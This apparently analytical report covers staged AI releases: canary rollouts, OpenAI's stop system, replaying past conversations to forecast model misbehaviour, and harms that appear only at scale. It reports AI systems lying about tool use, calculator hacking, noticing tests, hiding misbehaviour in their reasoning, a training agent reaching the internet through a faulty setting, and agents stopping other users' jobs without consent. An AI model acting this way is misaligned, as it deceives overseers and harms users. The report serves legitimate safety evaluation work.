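Google's simpler calculation also treats harm as proportional to the traffic exposed, because it assumes that detection takes equally long with and without a canary. But when detection depends on collecting enough conversations, it takes longer with a smaller canary. If the alarm requires 235,000 conversations, they will contain about 24 extra failures whether they come from a 10 percent canary in 34 minutes or a 0.1 percent canary in 56 hours.

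A small canary reduces harm mainly during delays that don't depend on traffic, such as the time before somebody reads an alert. One more day of delay causes 1,000 extra failures in the 10 percent canary but only 10 in the 0.1 percent one. Developers should therefore use a small canary if human review is slow, but can use a larger one and learn sooner if they have fast automatic rollback.

Rolling back takes time. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the GPT-4o update. The developer should rehearse the rollback before the release and keep enough servers ready for the old version. It should also check that the old version can read any files or user memories that the new one has saved. Rolling back also restores the old version's faults, so if the release fixed a dangerous flaw, the developer may need to switch off the affected feature instead.

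### OpenAI's reviews and stop system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides its safeguards into stages for research, use by staff and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before staff use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs further tests and examines alerts from staff use. Outsiders also test its most capable models. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

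日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that staff versions can have access to the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code. Such access may expose dangerous behaviour that an ordinary chat wouldn't.

OpenAI also has a central system for stopping research jobs, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It covers work such as model training and evaluation, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

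1. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop.
2. When the job next asks the model for output, the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the system refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, it refuses requests from all frontier research jobs by default. OpenAI's public services use separate methods for withdrawing models, so the 35-second figure doesn't indicate how quickly the company could roll back a ChatGPT release.

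A 35-second switch helps only if a person or an automatic rule gives the order promptly. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after 2.5 hours. Most of the delay came after the check began. OpenAI now pauses a job automatically when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

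### Harms that rollback can't undo

Stopping the agent couldn't retrieve the questions it had already sent. Similarly, rolling back to an old version can't make a leaked password or diagnosis private again, or recall an email. By then, an AI agent may have transferred money or deleted the only copy of a file, and people who acted on bad advice may have left a job or skipped medical treatment.

A canary release reduces the number of people who suffer such harm, but it can't guarantee that nobody will. For actions that are hard to reverse, the developer needs safeguards that apply before the action takes place. It could first let an agent draft emails without sending them, then let it send each one only with the user's approval, and later let it send without approval after a ten-minute delay, during which the user or a monitor can cancel the message. It could also back up files before the agent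 changes them. Each new permission could have its own canary release.

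## How well can replayed conversations predict the next deployment?

Deployment simulation replays past conversations using a new model, so a developer can look for failures before any user encounters the model. Nobody acts on the new answers, so even a dangerous one does no harm. The conversations come from ordinary users instead of volunteers or testers. In a rare direct measurement of transfer, Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real use.

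### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply.
3. Search the new replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
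4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

Suppose somebody asked the old model which visa they needed, read the answer, and then asked whether they could work while waiting. The replay keeps both questions and the first answer, and the new model writes only the reply to the second question.

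The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool.

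OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, measured by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7, and half of the forecasts were further off. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the rates ranged from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, and a forecaster can get a high correlation over such a range just by telling common failures from rare ones.

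### Which failures will become more common

The simplest use of a replay is to predict whether a failure will become more or less common. The researchers compared replays with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories.

Over three releases, the real rate in those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. According to Williams and colleagues, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent), and the adversarial prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

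The whole difference in score between the replays and the adversarial prompts comes from five cases, three of which concern extremist content. The adversarial prompts had produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they gave no prediction, which the researchers counted as wrong. The replays did give predictions, but these were based on only two or three extremist replies in a sample of 200,000, so some of the correct ones may have been luck. Without the extremism cases, the replays were right in 9 out of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7 out of 10.

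In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the adversarial prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, only which ones the replays predict will change. In the published figures, the replays predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. In one of the two mistakes, they predicted that compliance with requests about violent crime would fall by more than half with GPT-5.2, but it rose by about a quarter.

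### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the most demanding test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 categories.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
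| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, which was three times as often as GPT-5.2. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have missed the increase.

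The worst failure was calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 did 21 times as often as forecast. A developer relying on the replay would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but its rate tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Emotional reliance means that the model encourages harmful dependence on itself or manipulates the user. The forecast rate was slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was about two and a half times GPT-5.2's. In a product with ten million replies a day, the forecast rate would produce 1,060 such replies daily and the actual rate 3,210.

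Nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is the dangerous direction. If the developer had multiplied every forecast by four, all of them except the one for calculator hacking would have been at least as high as the actual rate. But that factor is chosen in hindsight, and the next model might need a larger one.

A canary release can catch the worst errors quickly. Suppose the first 20,000 replies go through the same grader. They should contain about 0.3 cases of calculator hacking if the forecast is right, and 7 at the rate that actually occurred. A rule that stops the rollout at three cases would have a 97 percent chance of stopping it at the actual rate, and a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm if the forecast is right. The replay gives an expected count for each kind of failure, which makes it much easier to tell when a stage is going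 badly.

### Simpler forecasts and a revised preregistration

The researchers had predicted that replays would beat the assumption that each rate stays where it was. They didn't, overall. To score a forecast p against K failures in N replies, the researchers used

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A forecast has a lower loss when it gives the observed number of failures a higher probability. The replay forecasts had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but their average loss was slightly higher. The calculator hacking category alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the net difference in average loss.

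A simpler measure is how many times too high or low each forecast was. By this measure, the replays were more accurate than the previous rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Using the previous rates as a forecast assumes no change, which is nearly right when little changes. But that forecast can never warn of a rise, so the replays are still more useful for detecting one in advance.

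The history of the forecasts also affects how much weight they deserve. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was therefore blind, but it wasn't available when OpenAI decided to launch.

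After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had both favoured the replays. One was a programming error in the forecasts from adversarial prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The p-value at each point in the table is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the replays if they were no better than the alternative.

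| Forecasts | Against previous rates | Against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The test behind these figures either keeps or reverses which method did better in each of the nine categories, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements. In the corrected analysis, 24 of them favour the replays at least as much as the actual results do, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

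That is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the comparison is not confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. OpenAI could have used only the March forecasts at launch, and those didn't clearly beat either alternative.

### Unrealistic surroundings and changed questions

A replay's forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product. The researchers separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which they could do only after release. That replay uses the messages users actually sent to GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from chance or from the simulation. The difference between that replay and the original forecast comes from the change in users' messages.

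The two errors multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real rate is 30 per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 10, and a replay of the old model's conversations gives 15. The surroundings cut the estimate to a third of the real rate, and the outdated messages then raise it by half. The resulting forecast is half the real rate, because the second error partly offsets the first.

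For GPT-5.4, the surroundings caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfectly realistic surroundings, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves the browser tool, so small differences in how the tool worked could plausibly have had a large effect.

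This is good news for developers, who can improve their own software but can't control what future users will ask. But the finding comes from neighbouring models with similar uses, and a larger change in the product could change users' questions more.

Conversations also become less representative as they age. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 sample began on 12 March. In earlier deployments, the typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt complicate that comparison. The researchers now think they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

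Before releasing a new model, a developer can measure the error from unrealistic surroundings by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself and comparing the resulting failure rates with the real ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 when preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was again a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI therefore replayed the same conversations with both models and compared the two simulations. It forecast that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10 percent less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30 percent less often. This comparison cancels any error that affects both models equally, but it wouldn't cancel an error in a simulated browser if the new model used the browser much more than the old one.

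Frequent improvements to the simulation make it hard to check past forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts from replays, but the software changed so much afterwards that OpenAI could no longer check them fairly. The card described the method as "still experimental" and said its biases were sometimes significant. It reported an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but suggested that removing personal details from the conversations might be producing false positives. *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the card, objected that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its alignment tests has to assume the worst until it does. That is a sensible rule for a release decision, especially as GPT-5.4 had fabricated facts two and a half times as often as forecast. A developer could also keep a frozen copy of the old simulation, so that it can still score past forecasts after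 building a better one.

### Whether the model notices the test

OpenAI has reported that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. To find out whether replays avoid this problem, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or tests. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1 percent of replayed ones (OpenAI's figure) and at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests. It could recognize the conventional tests from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

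The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, or thinking about how somebody will grade or monitor the work. They found it in 0.12 percent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 percent of conventional alignment tests. On every measure of awareness, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. This similarity is one of the method's clearest advantages, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the forecasts are.

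An average could still hide a problem if the few replays that a model recognises are also the ones that offer it a chance to do something seriously wrong. The forecast would then be too low for the most serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Astra replayed coding tasks from inside OpenAI, its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of them. The rate was 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap between those sessions and Astra's replays may come from Astra's habits rather than from flaws in the replay.

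To check whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can only detect awareness that a model writes down, and the same card reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in it.

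### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent that reads files, runs commands and sends requests to other systems. One session can involve hundreds of these actions, and each depends on the state of something outside the conversation, which the developer often can't recreate. The developer also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

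Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. For a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, they gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the original session, including what each tool had returned;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where commands could run;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
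- read-only access to network services.

Another model then saw the real continuation of a session beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one by mistake 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Later results were somewhat worse, at 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 percent for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol judged both of those tests and GPT-5.4 judged the first, so the judge may have improved while the simulation stayed the same. Looking realistic is also only indirect evidence that a simulation can forecast deployment, since forecasting requires the right failure rates. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the error bars of the real ones.

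The best evidence of transfer for agents comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The replays suggested that it would take seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI's monitoring found increases of similar size when staff used the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using a near-final version of Sol, which made forecasting easier than if all the sessions had come from the old model.

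For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks and forecast an improvement. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Despite having fewer flags overall, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use by its own staff, whose work differs from that of outside customers.

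### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat these studies because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. They can use WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

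In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat conversations through five OpenAI models and found that 95 percent of the estimated failure rates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is better than one might expect, because the original conversations were with models two or three years older and many were very short. Two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting. An outsider could use such an estimate to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to set a limit for a safety case.

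For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were on average about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat's users were chatting rather than handing over long jobs, so the sample has few of the situations in which these failures arise. Even so, the replays revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at about the same rate as in real use.

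Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Sheahan and Carroll found that when graders lost access to it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without knowing what they are.

Sheahan and Carroll also had an OpenAI model judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also appear in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Perhaps ordinary conversations reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or perhaps ordinary failures largely determine Petri's scores as well. They don't claim to know which. They also acknowledge that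 an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Nobody has checked the ranking against the other companies' real traffic. Every comparison with real traffic described here comes from OpenAI's researchers, who chose the categories, wrote the graders and built the simulation. They published their worst errors in detail, which makes the work more credible. Independent replication would still require another developer to run the same study on its own conversations.

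### Conversations that nobody has had yet

Replay largely solves the problem of an unrepresentative pilot for people who already use the product in ways the sample includes. Besides the temporary chats, business accounts and other traffic already mentioned, the ChatGPT study excluded staff use, the programming tool Codex, and the API through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Some of this excluded traffic may be riskier than average. For example, people may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive.

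Past conversations also contain attacks on the old model's defences, not the ones that people will devise against the new model's.

The replay tests one reply at a time. If a new model is a little more flattering than the old one, its first answer may change what the user says next, but the replay continues from the old model's answer and omits the conversation that would have followed. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns. That gives some reassurance about the average rates of these 20 categories, but very little about a harm that depends on how a long exchange develops.

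A replay may also leave out the rest of the product. The GPT-5.5 forecasts did not account for OpenAI's separate safety filters, so OpenAI expected the real rates of disallowed content to be lower. A replay can also underestimate problems when the surrounding software causes them. The Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning after an idle hour would have appeared in a replay only if the replay had run the same software and included the idle hour. OpenAI's replays of coding tasks with Astra were better designed in this respect because they used the production version of the software that runs its coding agent.

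The number of replayed conversations limits how rare a failure can be and still be measured. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a product with ten million replies a day, a failure just below that level would happen almost 50 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions oversample risky conversations and then correct for it, which could lower the limit. The graders also often depend on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and that reasoning may become less revealing in later models.

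The hardest conversations to replay are the ones people had no reason to start with the old model. If a new assistant can make payments, the old records contain few requests to pay a bill, because people who knew the old assistant couldn't do it didn't ask. Replaying ten times as many old conversations wouldn't supply those requests. The study covered models with broadly similar abilities and warns against treating its results as evidence about a step change in ability.

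A first stage can supply some of the missing conversations. The developer could give the payment feature to a small group, collect their requests, and replay those with each later version before widening access. OpenAI did something similar when it included staff sessions with the near-final GPT-5.6 Sol in its replays. The forecast is then limited by who supplied the conversations, since a pensioner paying the gas bill may use a new ability differently from OpenAI's engineers.

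## Which hazards appear only at large scale or after long use?

Some harms depend on how many other people use a system, and others on how long each person has used it. A random 1 percent of future users would have the right mix of ages, languages and tasks, but most people around them wouldn't have the system, and none of them would have had it for long. Neither a canary release nor a replay recreates widespread or long-term use.

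### A harm that looks flat

Suppose a system harms 1 + 9q² of every 1,000 users each month, where q is the share of the population that uses it. The 1 comes from a fault that would affect a user even if nobody else had the system. The 9q² could come from a fault that occurs only when two particular contacts of the user, such as the other two people in a shared booking, also have the system. If the developer assigns access at random, the chance that both contacts have it is q².

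| Share of population using the system | People harmed per 1,000 users | Total harmed in a population of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0009 | 10 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 51 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 109 |
| 30% | 1.81 | 543 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 1,625 |
| 100% | 10 | 10,000 |

If the harm didn't depend on other users, the 10 percent stage would produce about 100 cases instead of 109, and chance could easily cause a difference of that size. Between that stage and full adoption, the number of users grows tenfold, but the number of people harmed grows 92-fold. Reweighting can't help, because 1.09 is the correct rate for a population in which a tenth of people use the system.

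### Effects on people without the system

Interference can also affect people who never use the system, which distorts any comparison between them and the users. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, gave some of its workers an AI tool that writes cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed more than 5 million applications from before and after the change. Access to the tool made workers' letters match the job advertisements more closely and seemed to raise their chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 percent, though that estimate is fragile.

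The correlation between how well a cover letter matched the job and whether it got a reply fell by 52 percent, even for letters that workers wrote without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters were which, and they began to give more weight to workers' past records, which may hurt newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring. The workers with the tool may therefore have gained at the expense of the others, and a simple comparison of the two groups would make that look like a benefit. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so it may have caused part of the fall in the correlation.

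### The same wrong answer for everyone

Suppose 1,000 farms each decide when to plant. When they use their own judgement, each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing the year's harvest, so about 50 farms fail each year and hardly ever more than 75. Then they all start using the same assistant, which gives good advice in 98 percent of years and gives every farm the same wrong date in the other 2 percent. Average losses fall from 50 harvests a year to 20, but about once in fifty years all 1,000 farms fail together. A pilot with ten farms would probably show an improvement. Even in a bad year, the other 990 farms could make up for the ten lost harvests.

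Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. They showed that a shared rule can look best to each person who uses it but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its users' failures coincide.

A small stage can reveal part of this hazard. If 40 pilot users ask about the same tax deadline and 38 of them get the same wrong date, the developer knows that the error will repeat at full release. It is harder to tell whether people would share more mistakes than they did before the AI was released. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Many models may get a question wrong because it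 is difficult. Similarly, people might have shared a mistake before the AI was released because they relied on the same source.

### AI agents that share resources

A personal agent may work well until other people have one too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 AI agents one job each to submit to either of two simulated servers. One server could process six jobs per round, and the other could process two. In one test, all 16 agents chose the larger server. The ten it rejected then moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that moved back to the larger one.

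In another test, nine agents learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure. When they ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine went to that server, so only six jobs succeeded when eight could have. A trial with six or fewer of these agents would have shown no failures. With two other models, Ezaki and colleagues reduced the crowding by giving each agent a different number, without telling it what the number was for.

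Agents also have trouble sharing when they can send each other messages. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using up to five models and 77 scenarios. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
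| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of finished changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients calling a full clinic, with details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group had a special request. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams did. In almost every completed team order, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent met the request, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without the rule.

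Larger groups did worse. In the computing setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. Agents using OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run.

Every scenario included scarcity by design, so the results don't show how often such conflicts would occur in ordinary use. But a random pilot would rarely produce them. In a 1 percent stage, the agent of a researcher in a group of sixteen would share the computing budget with an average of 0.15 other agents, compared with fifteen at full adoption.

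### Attackers who learn from the release

When attackers share a new technique that also works on the old version, a control group may not reveal the damage. Suppose publicity about a new version leads people to such a technique, and failures rise from 1 to 5 per 10,000 conversations in both the canary and control groups. Comparing the groups shows no difference, although the release caused the increase. The developer therefore has to track the failure rate in each group over time as well as the difference between the groups.

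### Releasing to whole towns, schools or firms

A developer can reproduce full adoption on a small scale by giving the system to everyone in a few places. Suppose the population in the first example lives in 10,000 towns of equal size. Giving the system to 1 percent of people in every town produces a harm rate of 1.0009 per 1,000 users. Giving it to everyone in 100 randomly chosen towns reaches the same number of people but produces the full-deployment rate of 10 per 1,000, if people affect only others in their own town. If half of each person's relevant contacts live in other towns, the rate is about 3.3, which is below the full-deployment rate but still a clear warning.

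Statisticians call such groups clusters. The best cluster depends on how the harm spreads. A firm suits agents that share a calendar, and a school suits a homework assistant. For cover letters, the cluster would have to be a whole regional job market. No cluster can contain attackers who swap techniques online.

Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analyse a design that also varies the share of users between clusters:

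1. Randomly assign each cluster a share, such as 0, 15, 50 or 85 percent.
2. Give the system to that share of the people in the cluster, again chosen at random.
3. Compare users with people in the clusters where nobody has the system, and do the same for non-users.

If p is the share of users in a cluster, then

total effect = p × effect on users + (1 − p) × effect on non-users

The effect on non-users matters most when a product moves benefits from one person to another. Baird and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme that creates no jobs. Suppose half of a town takes the training, which raises employment by 4 percentage points among trainees and lowers it by 4 among everyone else. Comparing trainees with their untrained neighbours suggests a gain of 8 points, but the town's total employment hasn't changed.

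The design assumes that nothing spreads between clusters and that a person's average outcome depends on how many others in the cluster have the system, not on which ones. To find out whether harm rises in a straight line or a curve, the developer needs clusters with at least three different shares of people who have the system. With only two shares, the estimate of the slope is most precise at about 15 and 85 percent if outcomes within a cluster are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the best shares are even further apart.

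People in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, which reduces precision. With 100 towns of 1,000 people each and a correlation of only 0.01 within towns, the 100,000 participants provide about as much information as 9,100 independent people. Dividing the towns among several shares leaves even less information about each share, so the design is better suited to common harms than to very rare ones. It also concentrates the harm, since the 100 towns in the example would experience it at ten times the rate that scattered users would.

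### Drawing a curve through the stages

A staged rollout already produces results at several shares, so the developer could try to extend the curve to full adoption. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, show that this works under certain assumptions:

- The developer chooses at random who gets access at each stage.
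- Only a person's own access and that of their direct contacts affect their outcome.
- Each effect depends on the access of at most β people together.
- The contacts and the effects stay the same from stage to stage.

The average outcome across the whole population is then a polynomial in q of degree at most β. The developer can determine it from one measurement before the rollout and one at each of β stages, without knowing who anyone's contacts are.

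In the first example, a user and two contacts together produce the harm, so β is 3. If non-users come to no harm, the average across the population is q + 9q³. The harm per user, 1 + 9q², is only quadratic, so measurements at three stages determine it. For stages at 1, 5 and 10 percent, the forecast for full adoption is

237.5 × (rate at 1%) − 445.5 × (rate at 5%) + 209 × (rate at 10%)

With the exact rates of 1.0009, 1.0225 and 1.09, this gives the correct answer of 10. But the large multipliers magnify any error. If the developer measures 1.045 at the 5 percent stage instead of 1.0225, an error of about 2 percent, the forecast falls to zero.

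Chance variation would be a problem even in a population of a billion, where the three stages would have 10, 50 and 100 million users. The forecast would still have a standard error of about 3.2. Stages at 10, 30 and 50 percent would reduce that to about 0.04, but half a billion people would be using the system by the last stage.

Cortez and colleagues recommend choosing a low β when its true value is unknown. This reduces noise but can introduce bias. For example, a straight line through the results at 1 and 10 percent predicts a rate of only about 2 at full adoption. They tested their method only on simulated data, where it was right on average, while comparing people with and without access gave the wrong answer however large the population was.

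The method generally doesn't work for harms that begin above a threshold. Suppose the harm rate stays at 1 until 60 percent of the population uses the system, then jumps to 10. Stages at 10, 30 and 50 percent will all show a rate of 1, so the developer will forecast a rate of 1 at full adoption. More data from those stages will only make the developer more confident in that wrong forecast. The servers in the agent experiment had this kind of threshold, since agents that all chose the larger server had no trouble until there were more than six of them. A developer can sometimes find a threshold in other ways, such as looking up how many cars a street can carry or simulating heavy traffic on a server. Full adoption in a few clusters may also reveal it.

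Stages also happen at different times. If the 1 percent stage takes place in March and the 10 percent stage in June, a higher rate in June could come from more users, longer use or the exam season. Cortez and colleagues suggest estimating changes over time from people who don't yet have access, as long as enough of them remain. Giving access to different shares of users in different clusters during the same month avoids much of the problem.

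### Harm that builds up with use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups.

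Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of these average changes, such as holidays or the season.

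Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial, which some people spend with a chatbot in one evening. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about severe dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, the trial's 981 participants would include one or two such people.

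A later trial showed people's responses to an AI model changing from week to week. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model to act more or less interested in forming a relationship. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

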